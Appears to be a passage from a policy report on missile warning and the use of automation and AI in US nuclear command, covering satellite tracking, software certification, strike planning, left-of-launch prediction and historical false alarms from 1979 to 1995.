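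### What the tests have shown

The agency wanted to hold an exercise in which its eight demonstration satellites would detect a hypersonic weapon without an operator telling them where to look, form a track and pass it to the ground through relay satellites. In July 2024 it told GAO that it had replaced this exercise with smaller tests. In one, it tracked a short-range ballistic missile throughout its flight and into its final descent.

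That result was useful, but the satellites were still far from providing a warning service. Operators told them when to record, for ten minutes at a time, and the recordings took several days to reach the ground. To keep to the launch schedule, one contractor had launched its satellites without the software for onboard image processing. The first of them received the software in March 2025, after almost two years in orbit. By then, contractors had bought materials for the next two tranches of satellites, which limited what they could change.

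Pentagon officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the tracking layer. The Space Development Agency (SDA) replies that its contractors have repeatedly shown that their software can suppress clutter for several types of target. In October 2026, SDA was still looking for ways to detect harder targets along their whole flight paths, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Issues RFI for Tracking Layer Tranche 4 Demos*.

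The ground software is also late. Each satellite contractor supplies its own control system, and General Dynamics has to connect them all to a central system, SUPERNOVA, which builds the three-dimensional tracks. General Dynamics staff compared the result to a railway whose sections, laid by different companies, did not meet. The estimated cost of the tranche 1 ground contract rose from $325 million in 2022 to nearly $445 million in July 2024. In October 2025, a month after the first tranche 1 satellites were launched, the agency had still not finished reviewing whether the ground system was ready. The Space Force is separately building a ground system called FORGE to process data from SBIRS and Next-Gen OPIR.

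Three commands, including Strategic Command, told GAO they had little insight into how the agency chose its requirements. The commands worried that the satellites would not provide the data or coverage they needed. Some defence officials said they had learned of the programme's progress from the agency's LinkedIn posts.

### More tracks than people can sort

To detect dimmer targets, engineers have to lower the detection threshold, and many of the fainter signals that then register will be noise. Suppose, for illustration, that each satellite takes one ten-megapixel image a second, and that noise pushes one pixel in ten billion over the threshold. A hundred satellites would produce 360 false detections an hour. If engineers lowered the threshold until noise pushed one pixel in 100 million over it, the same satellites would produce 36,000 an hour.

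Software can discard most random flashes because they seldom line up from one image to the next. Aircraft, gas flares and some reflections last longer and can form convincing tracks. NORAD had a similar problem with radar in February 2023. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, NORAD changed filters that had been hiding small, slow objects. Operators then noticed more of them, and within days fighter aircraft shot down three. President Joe Biden later said the three were most likely private or research balloons.

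In a large attack, the software would also have to match each missile's track from one satellite with its track from another. If two satellites each detect 100 missiles, there are 10,000 possible pairs of tracks, and only 100 are right. A wrong pair can place a missile where there is none. The software also has to hand each track to new satellites every few minutes as the old ones move out of view.

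Nobody could process the sensor data by hand in the three minutes that Blair allows for the first assessment. The officers on duty can question the tracks on their screens, but they cannot easily notice a track that the software has discarded. Engineers therefore decide part of the assessment years earlier, when they choose the thresholds for discarding tracks.

### Independent evidence and shared software

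Dual phenomenology protects against errors that affect only one kind of sensor. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can mislead an infrared telescope, but it does not produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. Suppose infrared satellites and radars each give a false warning in one period out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, both will give false warnings in one period out of a million.

The protection weakens quickly if the sensors share software. Suppose that one in a hundred infrared false warnings comes from a fault that also puts a false track into the radar data. Both will then be wrong in about one period out of 91,000, eleven times as often as if their errors were independent. Combining data can also hide a disagreement between sensors. A screen that shows one merged track with a high confidence score may not reveal that the radar contributed almost nothing to it. Showing the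 separate infrared and radar results alongside the merged track would avoid this.

The tracking layer will provide another kind of confirmation by having two infrared satellites observe from different angles. The same reflection is unlikely to mislead both, since reflections depend on the observer's position. But both satellites measure heat, so they would not count as dual phenomenology, and both would detect a large fire or a harmless space launch.

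In a glide-vehicle attack, waiting for radar could use up most of the time a president has to respond. If officials accepted two infrared tracks as sufficient, the president could have many more minutes to launch on warning. But they would give up the radar check for the weapon that sensors have tracked least.

### Certifying a system that keeps changing

Before officials rely on a new source of nuclear warning, someone has to certify that it will detect real attacks, rarely raise false alarms and keep working in a nuclear war. When a system has only a few nearly identical satellites, engineers can test one design thoroughly and then change it as little as possible. It is not yet clear how they would get the same assurance for the tracking layer.

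The layer's three operational tranches come from eleven contractor orders. Two satellites of any two of those designs, or of the same design, could supply the two halves of a stereo track, which makes 66 combinations. Contractors will also update the software, and a new tranche will arrive every two years. GAO found that several contractors use the same supplier for their infrared sensors and clutter software. This leaves fewer combinations to test, but a flaw in that supplier's software could affect satellites from several companies.

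GAO found that the agency had overstated the technical maturity of its tracking satellites. The agency reported that they had reached level 6 on a nine-point scale before tranche 1 began, meaning that a prototype had worked in realistic conditions. But one contractor had rated its own flight software at level 4, which covers laboratory tests. GAO recommended that the agency assess new critical parts separately in each tranche, starting with tranche 3.

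The satellites are also vulnerable to radiation. In 1962 an American nuclear test in space, Starfish Prime, left radiation in low orbit that disabled several satellites. An attacker would struggle to shoot down hundreds of satellites individually but might damage many with one such explosion. The Congressional Research Service notes American concern that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in space. Albon (2024), in *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites*, reported on a study of extra protection that could change the design of later tranches.

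The Pentagon could avoid much of the problem by treating low-orbit tracks as extra information and continuing to base nuclear warnings on the large satellites and radars. A president would then gain less from the new satellites, but a fault in them would do less harm. Cancelling the polar pair would make this harder because the United States would depend on the smaller satellites for warning over the Arctic.

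### Russia's gaps

Russia has a wide ring of warning radars, but its warning satellites are much less dependable. It had no working ones for most of 2015, because the last of the Soviet-designed satellites had failed and the first of a new type, Tundra, did not launch until November. Russia had launched six Tundras by the end of 2022. Each can watch the northern hemisphere for only part of its orbit, so continuous coverage requires several. Russia does not say how many still work, but outside analysts who track their orbits have reported that some no longer make the corrections that keep them in position, which suggests that they have failed.

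Without satellites, Russian leaders would lose about half their warning time for an ICBM attack, because their radars might not detect the missiles until ten to fifteen minutes before impact. They would also have only radar evidence of the attack.

Most of the radar ring consists of Voronezh stations, which Russia has built since the 2000s. The Ukrainian drone attack on Armavir in May 2024 damaged one of the station's two radar buildings, according to commercial satellite images. Days later another drone targeted the station at Orsk, near Kazakhstan, where the extent of any damage is unclear. The Armavir radars face south, towards the Middle East and the waters beyond, so the attack may have weakened warning of missiles from submarines to the south, but it did not stop Russia from detecting American ICBMs coming over the Arctic. Damage to a radar matters more if there are too few satellites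 to cover the same area.

### China's new system

China has infrared warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit and several large ground radars. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 says the satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch. If that is right, China has gone from having almost no warning system to detecting launches nearly as fast as the United States. In October 2019 Putin said Russia was helping China build a missile warning system, though he did not say what Russia was supplying.

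Saltini and colleagues argue that China can adopt new technology faster because it has no Cold War equipment to adapt. However, the United States has recorded missile launches from space since the 1970s and has had decades to learn which events its sensors wrongly register as an attack. Because China started later, it probably has fewer recordings of foreign missiles to compare with a new track, and its officers have less experience of false warnings.

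Richter and Tom think Chinese researchers would like to merge all of China's sensor data into a single assessment. If China does so, those officers might also find it harder to tell whether radar had confirmed the infrared signal.

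## Automation in planning, advice and the transmission of orders

After officers judge a warning to be real, their staffs have to offer the president a choice of strikes, explain the consequences and get the order to the crews. In a March 2025 statement to Congress, Cotton called these steps "decide" and "direct", which follow "detect". Computers already help with all of them. It is uncertain how much of the officers' own work machine learning will take over, and the public evidence varies from task to task.

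| Task | What the software would take in | What it would produce | Who could check it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and revising strike options | Target lists, weapon performance, status of forces | Attack plans and damage estimates | Planners, lawyers and commanders | Ordinary planning software in use; artificial intelligence planned |
| Briefing leaders | Warning data, strike options, intelligence | Displays, summaries, perhaps a recommendation | Head of Strategic Command and advisers on the call | Tools in development |
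| Routing messages | State of each radio, satellite and cable link | A choice of path | Operators, mostly afterwards | A general's proposal |
| Monitoring forces | Maintenance records, equipment readings, unit reports | Status reports and predicted failures | Technicians and unit commanders | In use elsewhere in the Pentagon; planned or assumed for nuclear forces |
| Defending networks | Records of network traffic and activity | Alerts, perhaps automatic blocking | Cyber defence analysts | Work under way |

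### What Strategic Command has promised

American officials have become more open about using artificial intelligence in nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) points out that the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review did not mention AI directly, only new technologies for displaying and analysing information. By 2025 Cotton was telling Congress that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for any action critical to "informing" or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

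The word "informing" makes this promise broader than a ban on machines launching missiles. Read literally, it covers software that sorts intelligence for a president's briefing. But officers describe the human's job differently. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reported on a conference panel where Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer for nuclear matters, said the human would be the president, deciding whether to use the weapon. Major General Ty Neuman, head of plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, said the human was there to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". A president who chose among options that nobody had checked would fit Gebara's description but not Neuman's.

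Strategic Command said in its 2026 statement that it used artificial intelligence to expand leaders' "decision space". Cotton had used the same phrase a year earlier about NC3 modernisation as a whole. The phrase could mean more time, more options or better information, and increasing one can reduce another. For example, a president with seven minutes can spend more than two minutes on each of three options, but only 42 seconds on each of ten.

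### Writing and revising strike options

In adaptive nuclear planning, staffs choose weapons and aim points for each target, time the arrivals to avoid fratricide, and estimate the damage. They repeat the work when targets, forces or the president's aims change. For one warhead, the estimate multiplies several probabilities:

**Chance of destroying the target = survival before launch × reliability × penetration of defences × kill probability**

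Suppose that these are 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.94 (all invented). One warhead then has a 72 per cent chance of success, and two independent warheads have a 92 per cent chance. If the chance of getting through the defences is only 0.7, one warhead has a 53 per cent chance. A planner who wanted at least 90 per cent would then need four warheads instead of two, because three would give just under 90 per cent. A program that only estimated the strength of enemy defences, and did not propose targets, could therefore double the size of a strike.

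Planners have used computers for these calculations since the Cold War, and experts can inspect the formulas. Machine learning would make the work harder to check if it supplied the estimates or searched through more combinations of weapons and targets than people could review.

Cotton wants to produce plans faster. In Washington in November 2024, he said that if a president asked for something new, he would rather answer in "a couple of minutes" than in a couple of hours. He said he was talking about planning, not decision-making, and that his headquarters would never have anything like WOPR, the computer that takes over the missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

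Faster drafting of plans would matter little in a launch on warning, because the president would almost certainly choose a prepared plan. It would matter more in a regional war that had already turned nuclear, where the prepared plans might not fit. Chambers and colleagues expected a president in that situation to have hours or days anyway, and faster drafting could leave more of that time for discussion. It could also put pressure on lawyers to review plans more quickly. If software drafted a plan in two minutes and the lawyers still needed two hours, legal review would become the slowest step.

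Planners also have more to combine than they used to. Cotton described a two-year test, run with seven other regional and functional commands, of ways to combine nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, cyber operations and electronic warfare. Choosing one each from four nuclear options, five conventional ones and three cyber operations gives sixty possible plans. Staff would struggle to compare that many in a crisis without software, so the policy of mixing forces increases the need for automation.

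### Briefing the president

In October 2024 Cotton said that Strategic Command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" for complex situations where time is short. Such tools can filter information, predict outcomes or propose options, and each of these tasks is harder to check than the one before. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) argues that artificial intelligence could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information.

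A filter can leave out information, but an officer with access to the original reports can find the omission. Nobody, however, has records of nuclear exchanges to test a prediction of how Russia would respond to a particular strike. If software used such a prediction to rank options, the advisers on the call would have to judge the ranking without knowing how often the program was right.

In Blair's timeline, the head of Strategic Command has about a minute to brief the president. Nobody could examine the software in that minute, so any useful checking has to happen beforehand, in tests and exercises that include the people who would be on the call.

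Cotton also asked for a modernised conferencing system that gives everyone involved the same picture of events. Advisers would not have to compare different versions of the facts, but any mistake in the shared picture would reach all of them.

### Carrying the order to the crews

Neuman told the conference that artificial intelligence should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the president to the forces. A human operator could not do this, he said, because signals would be going in a hundred directions and an enemy might have compromised some of them. To choose a path, the software would need data on the condition of each link and any signs of jamming or intrusion.

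Neuman argued on the same panel that a person must stay in the loop, because a machine depends on its data, which may be corrupt. These two positions are hard to combine. If no operator can work out which path is safe, having one approve the software's choice provides little protection against bad data.

The danger is limited because crews check the codes in a launch order. Bad routing could delay or lose a genuine order, but it could not create a valid one. The benefit may also be small, because the military can send a message of about 150 characters over many links at once. If four independent links each had a 70 per cent chance of working, the message would get through about 99 times in 100, compared with 90 times in 100 if software chose a single link with a 90 per cent chance. Choosing a route matters more for the president's conference, which needs a steady two-way connection and much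 more capacity.

### Monitoring forces and defending networks

A commander has to know which missiles, submarines and bombers are ready before offering a president options that depend on them. Cotton said machine learning could report the status of his forces faster. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force, who spoke on the same panel as Neuman, suggested using past records to predict when communications equipment would fail and to plan upgrades.

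Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the supporting jobs that artificial intelligence already does in nuclear command systems. They mostly cite other researchers' surveys for this, and their detailed American examples are Army research on machine learning and NORAD's Pathfinder. The military does use such tools for maintenance outside nuclear command systems. Maintenance is a fairly low-risk place to start because a technician can inspect a part before anyone relies on the prediction. An error would matter more if a program wrongly listed a group of missiles as ready and a president chose a plan that needed them.

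The evidence is better for network defence. Strategic Command leads the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, which Congress ordered to improve monitoring of NC3 networks, from individual sites up to the whole system. Cotton said the command would add machine learning in a "tailored" way to spot intrusions and respond in time. Scharre and Depp (2026), defence analysts interviewed by War on the Rocks in June, name NC3 cybersecurity as an area where work on artificial intelligence is continuing.

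Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, who was about to succeed Cotton, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written answers that NC3 cybersecurity had made "tremendous strides" over two years (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). He said the director of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's communications, is also responsible for monitoring and defending NC3 networks.

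Human analysts have time to check an alert on a quiet day, but in a crisis an intruder might act within seconds. Some argue for this reason that software should block suspicious traffic without waiting for human approval. But a program that mistook a sudden burst of crisis messages for an attack could cut a link that the president needed. A program that only raises alerts avoids this danger but leaves the response to people who may be too slow.

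### Why modernisation increases the demand

Digital equipment makes automation possible and creates reasons to use it, neither of which depends on how fast missiles fly. An analogue radio or switch produces little that a program can read, while its digital replacement can record every message, fault and login. Cotton spoke of terabytes of data that "would otherwise hit the floor". At a conference in September 2025, Major General Brandon Parker, Strategic Command's director of global operations, said that NC3 modernisation would include automation, machine learning and artificial intelligence to help operators (Vergun, 2025, *War Department Continues Nuclear Modernization*). Digital equipment also gives hackers more ways in, as Hays warns, so defenders want machine learning to watch for them.

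Linking nuclear command and control to conventional forces brings in software that the Pentagon built for faster kinds of fighting. The Pentagon's plan for connecting all the services' sensors, commanders and weapons is called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2 when it includes allies. Integrating NC3 is the fourth of the plan's five lines of effort, according to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The plan has three stages, "sense", "make sense" and "act". Artificial intelligence belongs mainly to the second, where it sorts incoming information for commanders.

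A shared network can carry the results of machine learning into nuclear command without anyone deciding to use machine learning there. For example, a conventional headquarters might use a machine-learning program to identify mobile missile launchers in satellite images. A nuclear planner could then receive the locations over the network as ordinary target data. Unless each location carries a label showing how it was produced, the planner cannot tell that a program identified the launcher or what confidence level it assigned.

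It is unclear how soon this will happen. In 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress. Hays wants the Pentagon to keep nuclear safeguards non-negotiable as it aligns the two systems.

Officers also fear that a rival will be faster. Neuman told the conference that if the United States did not consider artificial intelligence, "then we're going to lose", and called speed probably the most critical thing. Correll wrote to the Senate that the military must "innovate at a faster pace than our adversaries". *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), published by the National Defense University, describes military competition as increasingly a contest for control over the "decision-space".

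This argument is sound for much of conventional war, where a ship may survive because it identified an enemy ship and fired first. The argument is weaker for nuclear retaliation. If Russian leaders took two minutes to order an attack instead of ten, their missiles would still need about thirty minutes to arrive, and an American president would have just as long to respond. Deciding faster also wouldn't help Russia find American submarines.

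A rival's speed matters more before a launch, because a rival that processes images faster has a better chance of destroying mobile missiles before they move. The owner of those missiles has good reason to worry. The worry can also spread without evidence, because governments keep their command systems secret and an officer who cannot tell how fast the other side has become may find it safer to assume the worst.

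### Acting before a missile is launched

"Left of launch" describes ways of stopping a missile before it is fired, such as hacking its control system, sabotaging its parts or bombing its launcher. The name comes from a timeline drawn from left to right, on which these actions come before the launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, who listed it among "non-kinetic" defences, which do not involve physical attack.

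In its 2019 missile defence review, the Trump administration treated attacks on missiles before launch, known as "left-of-launch" operations, as part of defence, alongside interceptors and the hardening of targets. Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability. The New Republic credits earlier left-of-launch operations with disrupting North Korean missile tests under Obama, but new missiles often fail without interference, and outsiders cannot tell whether sabotage or bad engineering caused a failure.

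Any such operation depends on knowing that a launch is coming. Prediction software could combine satellite images, intercepted communications, vehicle movements and news reports, and compare them with the activity that preceded earlier tests and exercises. It might then estimate the probability of a launch within the next day. A president would have to decide whether to wait, warn the other government, disperse American bombers, order a cyber operation or strike the launchers.

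A program that predicted a missile launch could give the president hours rather than minutes to decide, but infrared satellites and radars could not confirm the prediction, because no missile would have left the ground. The president would have to judge what another government intended to do, possibly before its leaders had decided. Intelligence about intentions is often too ambiguous to set a clear deadline, but a prediction of a launch by six o'clock the next morning would appear to set one.

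Rhombus Power, one company that sells this kind of prediction, has a $200 million Air Force contract for software to support strategic decisions, according to The New Republic. The magazine had earlier reported that the company's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and was right about 25,000 of them, or 78 per cent. This is weak evidence of how well the product would predict a nuclear launch, because the figure does not separate easy predictions from hard ones, or missed events from false alerts. If a program raised a false alert on one day in a hundred, and an enemy prepared an attack on only one day in ten years, there would be about 36 false alerts for every true one.

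The link to nuclear operations is also partly inference. A trade magazine reported in 2024 that Rhombus tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government, and The New Republic takes this as a sign that Rhombus's software could serve left-of-launch operations. That inference is plausible, but the tracking work is not evidence that the Pentagon uses the software to plan strikes on nuclear missiles.

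Good predictions can also calm a crisis, because a government that recognises a false threat has no need to hurry. Rhombus officials said their software had helped in this way when India and Pakistan were close to conflict. By their account, it picked out movements at Pakistani bases that an observer might wrongly have read as preparations to use nuclear weapons. This would be a strong example if it were independently confirmed.

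When software monitors a state's nuclear forces, that state's reaction may matter more than the software's accuracy. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, has said that using artificial intelligence to monitor other states' nuclear forces continuously is especially destabilising. A state that believes its missiles are under constant watch may scatter them early in a crisis, or let commanders fire without waiting for orders. Prediction software could easily classify the scattering as preparation for an attack.

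### Commercial models and missile defence

In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon argued with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, over how the military could use them. Anthropic barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the most advanced models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

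Missile attack became the test case in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that in December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help against hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People on the government's side said Amodei answered that officials should check with the company during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said instead that the company had made an offer on missile defence. In a defence official's version, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the weapon was an ICBM and the exchange took place in January. The accounts agree that the two sides argued about missile attack, but they don't establish exactly what Amodei said.

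SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael has since tied the dispute to Golden Dome. Fine Day Radio reports that he described having 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and said that a human operator might not be able to pick out the target by eye. That window is plausible for an interceptor in orbit that has to hit a missile during the few minutes its engines burn. The 90-second limit does not describe a president's decision on retaliation. An interceptor fired by mistake could be wasted or destroy a harmless space rocket, but a mistaken ICBM launch could start a nuclear war.

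The case for automating interceptors is therefore much stronger than the case for automating nuclear advice. But it is a weak argument for using language models, since computers have tracked and intercepted missiles for decades without them. None of these reports identifies Claude or any other commercial model as part of the nuclear command system.

### Nuclear uses in the back seat

Scharre and Depp, who wrote in 2024 about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence in nuclear command, concluded in June 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" as the Pentagon adopted the technology. They found that the Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used the technology to support intelligence and planning in the recent war with Iran.

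Official priorities are consistent with this. When senators asked Correll how he would promote NC3 modernisation, he stressed resilience, reliability and availability, much as Kadlec had, and did not mention faster decisions. Since taking command, he has listed machine learning and artificial intelligence as one of three trends changing the strategic environment, alongside information warfare and precision strike, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. This describes the environment his forces operate in and does not show that his own command system depends on the technology.

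Generals speaking at conferences also have reason to sound ambitious, because they are competing for money and staff. Their statements are better evidence of what they want than of what they have. Even so, artificial intelligence may come to play a larger role in nuclear planning. If officers grow used to drafting conventional plans with it, they may find it strange to do nuclear planning without it. The shared networks would also make it easier to move the software from conventional to nuclear planning.

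### Practice outside the United States

Russia has automated parts of its command system for decades. Since the 1980s a network called Kazbek has connected leaders' nuclear briefcases to the military command. Like Perimeter, it predates modern machine learning. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk discussion with former American arms control officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, considered why Russia might need an automated nuclear chain of command when the United States does not. One possible reason is that Russia depends more on land-based missiles and so has more to lose if a first strike cuts off its leaders. That is a reason to want a dependable way to send orders, which would not require software to choose the targets.

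China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step but say much remains to be done. The agreement does not rule out software that plans strikes or advises leaders. There is little public evidence of what software China's Rocket Force uses for either purpose.

Britain and France publish little about the software in their nuclear command systems, although both have promised to keep humans in control. Their leaders have less reason to rush a decision because neither country has silo missiles and each keeps at least one missile submarine at sea. They can wait for an attack to land and still be able to retaliate. Both countries may still adopt artificial intelligence for maintenance, communications or network defence.

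## False alarms and the judgement of ambiguous warnings

No country has ever had to detect a real nuclear missile attack, so false alarms are the closest warning crews have come to a real test. Four are cited repeatedly: American alarms in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995. Declassified memos and logs document the American cases almost minute by minute. No comparable Soviet or Russian log is public, so accounts of the other two rely largely on what participants said afterwards.

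### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The display also went automatically to command centres elsewhere in the United States, Canada and Britain. The warning came from a test scenario that had got into the live system, but the staff on duty could not tell at first that it was false. The Pentagon's war room called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president.

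Harold Brown, then defence secretary, set out the timeline in a report to Carter that accompanied Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed evidence that the attack was not real. The screens showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars had detected no missiles and the infrared satellites had registered no launches, though both were working normally. Officers could check this because some sensor data reached them directly, without passing through NORAD's computers.

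Brown wrote that officials judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's assessment, so the two figures may measure the time to different events. In Blair's launch timeline, officials would still be getting the president on the line at either point. If the screens had shown submarine missiles on a seven-minute flight, officials might have reached their judgement only as the first missiles were due to land. Even so, a careful commander would have had reason to doubt the attack after one minute.

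The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the false alarm occurred when data from software that was testing NORAD's computers somehow crossed into the live display. It calls the usual popular explanation, that a technician loaded the wrong training tape, a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

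Some accounts also exaggerate the response. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also says that their crews were alerted. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. NORAD did launch ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president. Brown had an interest in sounding reassuring, but his account was secret and admitted mistakes over the take-offs. Nothing in the timeline supports a congressional scientist's later claim to UPI (2019) that the computer network "came damn close to taking the country with it".

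### June 1980: random twos in a test message

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines worked. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff had no way of knowing that the message had changed.

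False numbers first appeared on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and a reserve command post's screen showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. This timeline combines *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), another report from Brown to Carter, with *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD paper.

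| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | The command orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference, the lowest level |
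| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and found, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens.

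It still took half an hour to finish. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically triggered protective measures, so the Pacific aircraft took off.

The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A software fix installed after the first alarm failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD declared the alarm false in under four minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to stand down. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists a threat assessment conference that day. This is probably a mistake, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, records that the alarm did not reach that level.

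The faulty chip doesn't explain all the false missile counts. A fault that writes the digit 2 could not have produced the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the six that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June. The National Security Archive also reports that Brown told Carter NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again.

The best-known story from these years comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, who heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Odom phoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to wake the president, he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. June is more consistent with the time of the call, because the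 3 June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. But the story is hard to reconcile with Brown's report that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. Either the story was exaggerated in retelling, or Brzezinski knew much less than the officers did.

With submarine missiles only minutes away, Strategic Air Command would have had to decide at once whether to get its bombers airborne. It could have recalled them, and only the president could have ordered a missile launch. Peter Huessy, a supporter of the ICBM force, argues in Warrior Maven that claims of a near miss in 1979 and 1980 are exaggerated. The records support him on how far the response went, but the alarms came in fairly calm circumstances. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that officials might have launched bombers "or worse" if the alarms had coincided with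 Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* dates the Soviet alarm to 26 September 1983, when the country's warning satellites had only recently entered service. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. That night the Sun, the satellite and high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight looked like rocket exhaust. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more.

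Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. By his own later account, the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but he reported a false alarm within minutes. He did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars then detected nothing. Petrov told an interviewer decades later that he was certain only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

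The evidence does not show that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything, and it is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on as genuine, since they would also have had to consider that radar had detected no missiles. The alarm came at a bad time, as relations with Washington were very tense and Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

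Two months after Petrov's false alarm, the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. These could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. If a satellite had warned of a Pershing attack, Soviet leaders would have had to decide how to respond long before Petrov's 23-minute wait was over.

### January 1995: a research rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It climbed to more than 1,400 km and came down near Spitsbergen after about 24 minutes. Russian radar operators saw a large object rising from the direction they would expect an American submarine to fire from. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar operators.

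By most accounts, it took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading away from Russia. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. That remark is the main basis for the claim that Russia came within minutes of launching. Yeltsin was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reasons to want to look in control. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that the alarm was that serious.

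Andøya is about 1,850 km from Moscow. In the model described earlier, a Trident missile on a standard path would cover that distance in 12.5 minutes, leaving about four minutes after an eight-minute assessment. On a flattened path, it would take seven minutes and land before the Russians knew where it was going.

### How often alarms occurred

Hart and Goldwater give the best published count. American command posts held 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to assess detections that might have been a threat to North America, or about one every four days. Four events in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference, the next level of alert, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

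The command posts also held 3,703 routine conferences in the same period. Most arose when sensors detected something real that was plainly no threat, or when crews moved or adjusted the sensors, so counting these conferences as false alarms would be misleading. NORAD estimated that faulty computers and communications equipment produced two or three false messages a year, but it had kept no records of them before June 1980.

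In 1979, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. Testimony summarised in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* shows that false events were still occurring in 1985. Both accounts concern equipment that the military has since replaced, and recent figures for false alerts are not public.

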